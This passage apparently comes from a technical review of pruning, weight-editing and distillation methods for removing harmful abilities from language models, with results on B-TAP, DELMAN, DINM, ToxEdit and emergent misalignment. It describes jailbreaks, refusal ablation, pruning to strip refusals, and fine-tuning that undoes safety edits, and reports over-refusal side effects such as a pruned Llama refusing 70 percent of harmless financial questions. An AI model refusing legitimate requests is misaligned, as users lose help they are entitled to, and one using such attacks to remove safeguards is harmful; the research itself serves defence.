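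Many of the weights that support harmful answers also support harmless ones, so B-TAP scores the weights a second time on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time it does use absolute values, since a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction deserves protection. The weights to prune are

(top q by support for harmful answers) − (top p by importance for ordinary tasks)

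and a weight that appears on both lists stays. The protected list is 10 to 18 times as long as the list of candidates, depending on the model. To choose p and q, the researchers looked for the settings that kept the most accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while bringing the model's harmfulness below a fixed limit.

Orgad and colleagues found that the subtraction leaves about 0.0005 percent of a model's weights, or 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. By comparison, pruning the same model to 50 percent sparsity with Wanda would remove about 4 billion.

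Two controls suggest that the effect depends on which weights are pruned. Pruning the same number of random weights, matched for size, had almost no effect on harmful answers or benchmark scores. Pruning the next weights in the ranking reduced harmful answers, but consistently less than pruning the top ones.

Computing gradients takes more memory than running a model. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, by Si, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a gradient-free way to find weights tied to unsafe behaviour. They report that the method needs only modest GPU resources and also works on quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision.

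### Harmful answers under attack

The main tests used three chat models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues gave them harmful requests from a different collection, covering adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific, relevant information as well as willingness to help.

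Chat models already refuse most direct requests, so the tests relied on jailbreaks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Pruning reduced Llama's score under this attack from 0.55 to 0.04, and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to 0.00. The table gives the average scores before and after pruning for five other attacks. A dash means the attack did not work on the unpruned model.

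| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request plus a jailbreak prompt | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Optimised string of characters after the request | 0.28 → 0.00 | – | – |
| Request encoded in Base64 | – | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

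Most of the reductions are large, with two exceptions. The first is Llama's response to prompts full of examples. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the original 0.22, so pruning didn't help. The second is fine-tuning on harmless data, which weakens a model's safety training. Pruning removed less than a third of the resulting harmfulness in the larger Qwen model. A provider that sells fine-tuning would have to test for this.

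The hardest test combined prefilling with refusal ablation, which alters the model so that it stops refusing and requires access to the weights. The pruned Llama scored 0.35, against 0.67 for the original, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, so a good deal of harmful ability remained in two of the three models. Other settings of p and q did better, with reductions of 82 to 95 percent and a loss of at most five points on TriviaQA, but those tests used requests from the same collection as the pruning data.

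When the pruned models failed under this attack, they often produced repeated characters or muddled sentences, so refusal alone can't explain the result. Pruning had impaired their ability to write the answer, at least in response to an openly harmful request.

Pruning modestly lowered scores on general benchmarks. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68 to 64 percent, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63 to 58 percent. The smaller Qwen model lost about four points on each. These losses are roughly as large as the five points Llama 3 lost on MMLU after RMU, though the benchmarks differ. Orgad and colleagues call the removal "surgical", which slightly overstates its precision given these losses.

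### Different harms share weights

A developer whose model is being used to write malware might want to remove only that ability, but B-TAP doesn't seem able to do so. Orgad and colleagues pruned the models using one kind of harm and tested them on another, after excluding requests that belonged to both. Pruning on any one kind of harm substantially reduced all the others. For example, pruning on malware also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights B-TAP chose for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those it chose for trivia questions.

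This helps a developer who wants to stop all of these harms, since a few hundred examples of one give some protection against others. It is a drawback for a developer with a narrower policy, such as a service for novelists that may want to block malware but allow violent or sexual fiction. Pruning to block malware is likely to make the model worse at writing that fiction.

The overlap appears to come largely from safety training. With a permitted loss of five points on TriviaQA, pruning reduced harmful answers under prefilling by 92 percent in the chat version of Llama, but by only 48 percent in the version that had only been pre-trained. Qwen's pre-trained models behaved almost like its chat models. They also refused 40 to 48 percent of harmful requests, which suggests that their pre-training text contained examples of refusals.

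OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, shows the change more closely because its developers publish copies from each stage of training. In the first stage of post-training, the model learns to imitate good answers, and in the second it learns to prefer better answers over worse ones. With refusals disabled and a permitted loss of ten points, pruning reduced harmful answers by 39 percent after the first stage and by 94 percent after the second. The reduction was 40 percent in Mistral, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training.

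Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates the weights behind harmful answers in a compact set, but they say a more controlled study is needed to show which part of training is responsible. Model size also mattered. In Qwen2.5 models, harmful answers could not be separated from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, and at 7 billion they could be separated only with a significant loss of that ability. The two were easiest to separate in the 14-billion and 32-billion versions. B-TAP may therefore suit large, well-trained chat models and be nearly useless on small or purely pre-trained ones.

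Shared weights may also help explain emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers pruned the weights that supported one kind of bad advice (medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice), then fine-tuned the models on the same kind or another. Pruning substantially reduced the spread to other subjects, and it usually worked about as well when the two kinds differed. However, the pruned models learned the bad advice as well as unpruned models did. Pruning aimed at harmful answers reduced the spread only occasionally, so a developer worried about both harmful answers and emergent misalignment would have to prune for each.

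### Legitimate requests that the pruned model refuses

General benchmarks did not detect the most serious side effect, which was that the pruned Llama refused many harmless financial questions. Some requests for financial advice are harmful, such as those for help with insider trading, but most are not. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless financial questions to see whether pruning affected the answers. The original Llama refused 2 percent of them, and the pruned Llama refused 70 percent. The share answered in full fell from 86 to 12 percent.

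The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten, but the smaller one now apologised in 73 percent of its responses and the larger one in 46 percent, usually before answering.

The pruned models also refused to discuss harm, which content moderators and security teams need models to do. Pruning raised the smaller Qwen model's refusal rate from 1 to 99 percent when it was asked to explain why a request was harmful, and from zero to 91 percent when it was asked only to say yes or no to whether a request was harmful. Llama refused half of the requests for an explanation before pruning and all of them afterward.

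The pruned models largely kept their ability to explain. Once prefilling bypassed the refusals, another model acting as judge gave Llama's explanations 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning, and Qwen's 3.9, down from 5.0. However, Llama wrongly called 32 percent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 percent.

Orgad and colleagues emphasise that a model can lose the ability to write harmful content while keeping its understanding of harm. Their results support this as a claim about the model's internals, but are less encouraging about the model as a product, because an ordinary user can't prefill the answer and would just see a refusal.

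The researchers present B-TAP as a way to gain insight into how models work, and say it is not a defence ready for deployment.

### A skill, a fact and a readiness to comply

Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge to test whether any ability would separate as cleanly. They used 1,000 trivia questions to find the weights that supported correct answers, then pruned those weights. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. The researchers suggest that recalling facts relies on low-level language processing that many other abilities share.

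The comparison is somewhat uneven because a harmful answer scores high only if it contains specific information. Removing a model's factual recall should therefore lower its harm score too, but there is no similar reason for removing harmful answers to lower its trivia score. The experiment also tried to remove factual recall in general, which is a far broader target than one dangerous fact or a single subject, so it doesn't rule out pruning a particular piece of knowledge separately.

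Even so, the results suggest that how well a capability separates depends on whether training taught the model to distinguish it from others. Coding separated partially from general text, and factual recall hardly separated from anything. Harmful answering separated well, but only in models trained to treat harmful requests differently. Safety training includes many examples of which requests to answer and which to refuse, while nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to keep the chemistry of explosives apart from the rest of chemistry.

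For a developer, this means that selectivity depends first on the kind of misuse. Targeted pruning looks promising when people use a jailbreak to get things that they openly ask for and that the model already recognises as harmful. It looks much less promising when the request seems innocent. A user can present a phishing email as a notice from a bank's own security team, or split a hacking task into ordinary programming questions. B-TAP leaves the facts and skills behind those answers in the model, and the tests of harmfulness all started from openly harmful requests.

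B-TAP's worst side effects were on the model's responses to harmless requests that resemble the ones it has learned to refuse. B-TAP used ordinary instructions with anything related to safety filtered out, so they did little to protect these responses. The retain set therefore needs legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as questions from security researchers, doctors and financial advisers. Including them might reduce the side effects, but it might also protect some of the weights that need to be pruned.

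### Undoing a targeted prune

A developer can easily undo the pruning of single weights in a hosted model. For a model with 8 billion weights, the developer only has to save the positions and old values of about 40,000 weights, which would fit in a file of under half a megabyte. Deleted neurons can be restored the same way, but the file is larger.

Tampering is harder to rule out. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned both the original and the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples. This partially restored the pruned models' harmful answers, as measured by StrongREJECT. Another model then rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The original models' median score was 9, while the pruned models produced many more answers that scored between 1 and 4.

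Many of the weaker answers looked like harmful responses but lacked the content. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the original Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned version gave a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the two answers 0.95 and 0.81, so using it alone would have overstated the recovery. But thirty examples is a very small training set, and an attacker with the weights could easily use thousands. The experiment also can't distinguish removal from suppression because it has no oracle for comparison.

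Attackers can also use targeted pruning to reduce a model's refusals. Orgad and colleagues cut Llama's refusals of direct harmful requests from 85 to 6 percent by zeroing the weights with the most positive scores. Pochinkov and Schoots thought their method unlikely to produce a model more harmful than the original, because it isolates an ability without improving it, but this doesn't hold when the target is refusal.

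Removing refusals may be easier than removing harmful answers. Using an older method that prunes many more weights, the researchers disabled refusals by changing only five to seven consecutive layers. The weights behind harmful answers were few but spread across many layers. In Llama, pruning them had its full effect only when it covered at least half the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

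## Editing weights to change chosen responses

Weight editing can replace one response with another, whereas pruning can only remove what a weight contributes. For a developer trying to limit misuse, the new response is usually a refusal. A single edit can take seconds, but the model also uses the edited weights for every other request, so an edit is only useful if most of those requests get the same answers as before.

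### From correcting facts to refusing requests

Researchers first developed weight editing to correct facts. For example, an edit might change a model's answer to "Which company does Tim Cook run?" from "Google" to "Apple". *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists three usual tests of success. The edited model should give the new answer (reliability), still give it when the question is reworded (generalisation), and answer unrelated questions as before (locality, which is close to selectivity).

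The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022. As Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalpel and Brush*, ROME traces a factual answer to the MLPs of the middle layers and replaces the fact by making a small change to the weights there. MEMIT, from the same year, extends the method to thousands of facts.

### The rank-one edit and its side effects

ROME edits the matrix W that turns an MLP's activations into its output. Earlier, "key" and "value" referred to a pair belonging to each neuron, but in editing methods the key k is the vector of all the neurons' activations for a token, and the value is the output Wk. An edit changes W so that one chosen key, k\*, produces a new value, v\*.

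Many different matrices would do this. ROME looks for the one that least disturbs the values of other keys, which it collects by running the model on ordinary text. It summarises these keys in a matrix C, which records how the neurons' activations relate, as SparseGPT's matrix H does for inputs. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the difference between the new value and the old one. If the edit must add exactly r to the output for k\*, the total squared disturbance to the other outputs is smallest when

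W′ = W + r uᵀ / (u · k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, u, and mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. The output for any other key k changes by

r · (u · k) / (u · k\*)

so a key receives more of the change the more it overlaps with u.

For example, let W and C both be the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and suppose the edit should make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 1). Then r is (−1, 1), u is (1, 0), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

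| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the target key's output as intended and has no effect on the key at right angles to it. The third key overlaps with the target by 0.6, so its output undergoes 60 percent of the change, which is unintended. This kind of overlap causes collateral damage. For example, if the target key represents "bomb" in a request for instructions, the third might represent the same word in a question about the Second World War.

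The matrix C can reduce the damage. Suppose the target key is (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the second direction much more than the first, so that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If C were the identity matrix, the key (0, 1) would receive half of the change. With this C, it receives only 10 percent, and (1, 0), which matters less for ordinary text, receives 90 percent. But C reflects only the text used to compute it, so legitimate questions that seldom appear in that text, such as a security researcher's, get little protection.

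### How DELMAN links harmful words to a refusal

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, use this kind of edit against jailbreaks. They argue that a defence for a deployed model should change few weights, leave ordinary use unaffected and adapt to new attacks without extensive retraining. The DELMAN method gives the keys of harmful words a new value that leads to a refusal.

DELMAN starts with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. GPT-4 picks out the words or phrases that make each request harmful, then writes five harmless sentences containing each one. DELMAN runs the model on these sentences and averages the five keys, so that the average represents the word or phrase more than any one context.

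Next it searches for a value that makes the model refuse. Starting from the harmful request, it replaces the MLP's output at one position with a trial vector v and adjusts v over 25 training steps to minimise

−log P(refusal | harmful request) + λ · KL(edited, original | "What is [harmful word]?")

The first term is low when the model is likely to answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that," which is the target answer for all 200 requests. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change on a neutral question about the same word. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. This term discourages any value that would also make the model refuse to explain what a bomb is. In the experiments, λ was 0.0625.

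The last step writes all the new pairs into the weights at once:

W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys, and the columns of R are the differences between their new and old values. This formula, which comes from MEMIT, balances the new associations against the old ones instead of enforcing the new ones exactly. In the two-by-two example, it would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target. DELMAN spreads the change over two layers, the seventh and eighth in both models tested, to avoid a large change in either.

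### Attack success and ordinary use after DELMAN

The experiments used two chat models with 7 billion weights each: Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and Llama 2, which has much more. The researchers attacked both models with three kinds of jailbreak, using requests from HarmBench and three other collections. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that gets past the model's refusals, while PAIR rewrites the request. To check ordinary use, the researchers ran MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

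The table compares DELMAN with three other defences. One fine-tunes the model through an adapter, SafeDecoding adjusts token probabilities as the model generates text, and LED fine-tunes a few selected layers. The table gives average attack success in percent.

| Defence | Vicuna: attack success | Vicuna: MT-Bench | Llama 2: attack success | Llama 2: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 6.77 | 23.2 | 6.89 |
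| Adapter fine-tuning | 23.2 | 5.64 | 8.6 | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7 | 6.61 | 1.2 | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8 | 3.70 | 2.6 | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7 | 6.84 | 0.1 | 6.31 |

DELMAN stopped the most attacks on both models. It did not lower Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but it lowered Llama 2's by about 8 percent. On seven narrower tasks, such as summarising and answering questions about a passage, scores after editing were mostly within two points of the original on a 100-point scale. The comparison with LED needs some caution because Wang and colleagues had to rebuild LED from its published description.

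The choice of words to edit mattered a great deal. When the researchers edited the third-to-last word of each request instead of the harmful one, attack success still fell, but MT-Bench scores also fell significantly. Such words are common in harmless requests, so their keys overlap with much of what ordinary users write. Editing rarer words like "counterfeit" does less damage, but most of it affects people who use those words legitimately. MT-Bench and the seven tasks were not designed around such words, and the neutral questions in training all had the same simple form. Good scores are therefore weak evidence of how the edited model would treat a bank employee who asks how to recognise counterfeit notes.

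DELMAN edits based on one type of harm often protected against others. For example, an edit for chemical and biological requests also made misinformation attacks succeed less often. The keys of harmful words from different categories overlapped considerably, which would explain this. Like B-TAP, DELMAN is therefore a poor fit for a developer who wants to block only malware.

The researchers also made four edits in a row on Llama 2, each for a different category of harm. Attack success on HarmBench fell with each edit, and the later edits did not undo the earlier ones. This is encouraging for developers who want to respond to new jailbreaks as they appear, but four edits is a short sequence, and the paper calls for more work on drift over longer periods. The researchers also did not test models as large as 70 billion weights.

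### Over-editing in DINM and ToxEdit

Some researchers doubt that an edit should depend on particular words. A factual question has a clear subject to edit, but a jailbreak may run to several paragraphs without one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, therefore developed DINM, which searches for a layer where the model processes safe and unsafe answers differently.

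DINM needs one jailbreak prompt, one unsafe answer and one safe answer. It runs the model on both answers and compares the vectors after each layer. It treats the layer with the greatest distance between them as the "toxic layer", then trains that layer's output matrix for a few steps. The loss is

c · (−log P(safe answer | jailbreak)) + KL(edited, original | ordinary request)

where c sets the balance between the two terms. DINM thus has the same kind of goal as DELMAN but reaches it by training one matrix, without a formula that gives the answer directly.

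Editing Llama 2's weights using a single example raised its average share of safe responses to new harmful questions and new jailbreaks from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. The edit appeared to have little effect on general ability, as accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 55.2 to 53.4 percent.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, compared models' answers to harmless instructions before and after editing and found much more damage than earlier testing had. They call this problem over-editing, where the model refuses ordinary requests, such as one for advice on aiming a slingshot. Their method, ToxEdit, copies one MLP output matrix and edits only the copy. A small classifier, trained on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, uses the model's internal vector for the last token of the request to classify it as harmful or harmless. The model uses the edited copy for harmful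 requests and the original for the rest.

The table shows the average share of safe responses in the generalisation tests and how similar the answers to harmless instructions were to the unedited model's, where 100 means identical.

| Model | DINM: safe responses | DINM: similarity | ToxEdit: safe responses | ToxEdit: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 99.4 | 3.9 | 98.6 | 95.4 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 86.7 | 13.6 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
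| Mistral, 7B | 74.0 | 66.2 | 98.0 | 94.6 |

DINM made Llama 3 almost perfectly safe, but the edited model was almost useless for harmless requests. Its fluency score on those requests fell from 7.9 to 1.2, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only trivia accuracy would have missed the damage. DINM's KL term was meant to prevent this damage, but it compares the original and edited models on very little ordinary text. A low similarity score between the two models' answers doesn't prove damage, because different answers can be equally good, but the drop in fluency suggests that much of the difference was harmful.

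ToxEdit's good results come from its classifier. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request through the edited matrix, similarity on Llama 3 fell from 95.4 to 6.7. The edit itself was no more selective than DINM's. In effect, ToxEdit is a filter inside the model, with a filter's weaknesses. When the classifier's training prompts included no jailbreaks, the share of safe responses to new questions with new jailbreaks fell from 98.7 to 74.4 percent, so an unfamiliar style of attack may get past it. Anyone who holds the weights can also bypass the edit by making the model always use the original matrix, which ToxEdit keeps intact.

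### An edit built from 25 pairs of prompts

DELMAN and DINM both calculate gradients, but the method in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not. It uses 25 general-knowledge questions, each asked once with an instruction to answer falsely and once with an instruction to answer truthfully, and the model only has to read the prompts.

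The method scores weights much as Wanda does, but it compares the strength of each input across the two conditions. For input j, let Fⱼ be its average norm under orders to lie and Tⱼ its average norm under orders to tell the truth. A weight's score is

|Wᵢⱼ| · (v · Fⱼ − (1 − v) · Tⱼ)

With the standard setting of v, about 0.27, the part in brackets is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is told to lie as in the other condition. An input with norms of 6 and 2 passes this test, while one with norms of 20 and 10 fails, even though it is more active in both conditions. The edit takes the top 4 percent of weights in each matrix and shrinks them, sets them to zero or reverses their signs, whichever works best on a validation set. Most of these weights contribute nothing, since fewer than 1 percent have inputs that pass the test and these account for the whole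 effect.

On a benchmark in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user, five models answered honestly 63.0 percent of the time on average before the edit and 84.9 percent after it. With a system prompt that demanded honesty, the rate was 77.4 percent. A second edit, built from 25 questions about gender, reduced sexist answers to prompts requesting them from 57.9 to 24.3 percent. Adding a system prompt that asked for fairness lowered the rate to 11.9 percent. Both behaviours involve obeying a bad instruction, so the method might extend to other misuse, but neither test covers malware or weapons.

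The honesty edit considerably reduced general ability. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 points on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In a separate test with only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 12.9 points on average and by 32 points on Llama. This measure is bound to look worse because accuracy on those questions can't rise, but it shows how many correct answers an edit can disturb. The share of prompts whose formatting instructions the models followed exactly also fell by 6.2 points on average.

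Some of this loss is avoidable. When the researchers chose the strength of each edit, they checked perplexity and honesty but not MMLU. When they rejected any setting that lowered MMLU accuracy on the validation questions by more than two points, and applied the same rule to the alternative methods, their method still did best on average. Anyone choosing the strength of an edit should include such a check from the start.

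Four of the edited models complied 8 to 29 percentage points less often when given 150 legitimate requests for stories, role-play and counterfactuals, a drop that a benchmark check would not have caught. They mostly corrected the false statement the user had asked for rather than refusing outright. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest using a richer set of desirable prompts in the comparison. The current set contains only orders to tell the truth, so it gives the method no way to distinguish lies from fiction.

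The edit did not reduce lying when the prompt made honesty disadvantageous but did not tell the model to lie. In conversations that already contained a false answer, the edit did worse than the alternative it was compared with, by an average of 14.3 points.

### Damage from repeated edits

A developer that responds to incidents by editing weights will make many edits. Li and colleagues tested the effect of applying factual edits one after another to the same model. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent for three methods on two 7-billion-weight models. PMET belongs to the same family of methods as ROME and MEMIT.

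| Edits | ROME, Llama 2 | MEMIT, Llama 2 | PMET, Llama 2 | MEMIT, Mistral | PMET, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 62 | 62 |
| 10 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 63 | 62 |
| 20 | 44 | 46 | 46 | 63 | 0 |
| 50 | 27 | 46 | 46 | 62 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 44 | 46 | 25 | 0 |

A score of zero, far below chance, means the model no longer gives usable answers. After enough edits, the models produced empty text or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect. MEMIT had this effect on Llama 2 by 500 edits. PMET left Llama 2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits but broke Mistral between 10 and 20, so the safe number of edits for one model is a poor guide to the safe number for another.

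The collapse is often sudden. Fifty MEMIT edits left Mistral's MMLU score unchanged, but another fifty reduced it to chance level. Under the rank-one formula, each edit slightly changes the outputs for overlapping keys. The collapse may be sudden partly because later layers can tolerate the sum of these changes up to a point. In some cases, other benchmarks showed damage before MMLU did. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost less than two points on MMLU but about a third of its score on school mathematics problems.

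These results don't translate directly to DELMAN. It solves for the keys from all 200 requests together, so each new association is fitted alongside the others, whereas Li and colleagues mainly added facts one at a time. Larger models and chat models also tended to hold up somewhat better. A sensible precaution would be to start from the original weights each time and apply all the associations needed so far in one batch. This prevents errors from earlier rounds from building up, although a large batch can still do damage.

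Li and colleagues also conclude that even a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, but their evidence for this is weak. They tested whether the model answers truthfully and whether it can classify statements as hateful or not, and neither test measures refusals. On the classification test, Llama 2's chat version scored 51.8 percent before any edits and 48.7 after 20 ROME edits. This test seems a poor measure of safety, because the score recovered to 51.4 after 100 edits, when the model no longer produced answers on other tests.

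### How long the edits took

Li and colleagues timed five methods on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, using a single GPU.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 10 s | 2 min 1 s |
| SERAC | 20 s | 1 min 24 s |
| MEND | 24 s | 2 min 17 s |
| ROME | 2 min 1 s | 16 min 31 s |
| MEMIT | 4 min 30 s | 40 min 14 s |

The table leaves out drawbacks of the three fastest methods. MEND and SERAC need training before they can make any edit. GRACE and SERAC add components instead of changing the weights, which prevents the model from running on standard high-speed serving software. ToxEdit's classifier and second matrix may well cause the same problem. MEMIT also requires computing the matrix C, but a developer can do this once, before any incident. Ten thousand MEMIT edits took about 120 hours.

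MEMIT's times are the closest guide to how long DELMAN takes, because both use the same update formula, though DELMAN also needs GPT-4 to extract words and write sentences. An edit for a handful of new jailbreaks should still take minutes on a model of this size. For a small batch of edits, testing takes up most of the time needed to get a usable model. One run of MMLU on the same model took 103 minutes with fast serving software and 14 hours without it, and finding over-editing requires further tests with real user requests.

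### Rolling back an edit

An edit adds a matrix Δ to the weights, so a developer that stores Δ can subtract it later. A rank-one Δ takes little space to store because it is the product of two vectors. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, an MLP output matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, or about 45 million weights, but the two vectors contain only 15,104 numbers in total. Adapters save space in the same way.

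Subtracting the calculated Δ from the edited weights may not restore exactly the old values, because the edited weights may have been rounded. Koltcov and colleagues, for example, add their edits at high precision and then round the result to the 16-bit format in which the model stores its weights. The developer can avoid this problem by storing the difference between the two saved versions, or by keeping a copy of the original matrix.

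ROME and MEMIT calculate each edit from the current weights, so a fifth edit depends on the first four. Subtracting only the second would leave the later ones fitted to weights that included it. It is safer to undo edits in reverse order, or to return to the original weights and recompute the edits worth keeping.

### Edits after training and what they leave behind

An attacker doesn't need Δ to undo a safety edit. DELMAN makes the model refuse in response to certain keys by changing one matrix in each of two layers. The rest of the network still holds any information it had about counterfeiting or explosives. The edit is designed to suppress that information, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to weaken the link between those keys and the refusal. A relearning test would measure how much fine-tuning that takes. The attacks on DELMAN all used the prompt, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny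 and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't change the weights. Neither result is therefore a reason to trust an edit in an open-weight model.

"Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing" argues that ordinary safety training only suppresses the activity of toxic parts of the model, while its editing method, DINM, permanently changes the weights. But a permanent change to weights does not necessarily remove an ability, because other weights may still support it.

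*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a case where this seems to have happened. In emergent misalignment, bad behavior learned from narrow training spreads to other subjects. Nadaf first looked for a "persona" pattern in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The model read identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and Nadaf used the differences between its internal vectors to define a small set of directions. When these directions were added to the untouched model's vectors, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were broadly misaligned.

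Nadaf then tried three ways of editing the disposition out after training:

- The first tried to remove the general disposition while sparing the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. The ability suffered more than the disposition did.
- The second subtracted the persona directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. They accounted for only 0.3 percent of those changes, and misalignment did not fall.
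- The third removed the directions from the matrices that write into the model's internal vectors, then added them back to the vectors in increasing doses. Misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model.

The third experiment can distinguish suppression from removal without fine-tuning, because a model that had lost the disposition should have needed a larger dose. When Nadaf searched the edited model for the persona directions again, about 97 percent of what turned up lay within the directions that the edit had supposedly cleared.

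Removing the same directions from the internal vectors throughout fine-tuning worked far better, reducing misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. This is no loss when that behaviour is giving bad advice, but it is unclear whether the method blocks misalignment specifically or any portrayal of a bad character.

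Editing might still be able to remove such a disposition, even though these three edits failed. All three translated the persona directions into weights in the same simple way, and the result barely overlapped with the weight changes that produce misalignment. Nadaf identified a more promising set of directions in the weights but did not try editing them after training. The study also covers only one model. One edited version became more misaligned again when Nadaf used a prompt that invited the bad behaviour, so developers have reason to test with such prompts.

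## Distillation into a new model: Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO

Fine-tuning can undo an edit because most of the weights that supported the forbidden ability are still in place. Distillation can avoid this problem because the developer trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher) and leaves the old weights behind. Lee and colleagues found that if the developer first suppresses an ability in the teacher, the student may need almost as much retraining to gain it as a model that never saw the forbidden material. But distillation takes far more computation than an edit, and the best evidence comes from very small models.

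### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In pre-training, a model learns from the token that actually came next in the text. In distillation, it learns from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The usual loss is the KL divergence, which DELMAN and DINM also use to limit side effects:

KL(teacher, student) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose a company has data centres in Leeds and Turin, and the training text contains the sentence "The company has a data centre in Leeds." Just before the last word, the two models give these probabilities:

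| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Turin | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Treating "anything else" as a single token, the loss is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.05) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.32

Distillation reduces this loss mainly by raising the student's probability for Turin towards 0.30. The student therefore learns about the Turin site from a sentence that mentions only Leeds.

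This is why ordinary distillation doesn't remove an ability that the teacher still shows, even if the developer deletes all the forbidden material from the training text. Lee and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, and the student still did well on the material they had removed. Filtering worked when the forbidden material was in Korean and the rest in English, presumably because a teacher given English text rarely predicts Korean words. Malware has much more in common with ordinary code than Korean has with English, so filtering would probably work less well for malware.

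*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports the same kind of leak, in which students picked up facts that their teachers had memorised but that the experimenters had held out of the students' training. Most of the work uses simple networks, and the paper reports the leak in only one language model.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), students trained with the KL loss recovered 78 percent of the teacher's advantage in generalisation over ordinary fine-tuning, but inherited only 2 percent of the teacher's memorisation. Distillation might therefore help protect privacy or copyright even without an unlearning step. It is much less promising for removing a skill like writing phishing emails, because skills are part of what generalises.

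### Two models with the same answers

Most unlearning methods train a model to produce different outputs. To find the most this approach can achieve, Lee and colleagues trained small models in two settings. In each, a "reference" model learned both the wanted and the forbidden material, and an "oracle" model learned only the wanted material.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 million | 300 million |
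| Wanted ability | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Forbidden ability | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Reference model's training text | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens of arithmetic and English |

They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both wanted and forbidden material. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL loss fell close to zero for both, so their outputs almost matched the oracle's.

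The researchers ran the relearning test at ten learning rates. In the language setting, each run used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1 percent of what the reference model was originally trained on. The student that started from the reference model's weights regained the forbidden ability quickly at every learning rate, while the randomly initialised student relearned it at about the same pace as the oracle.

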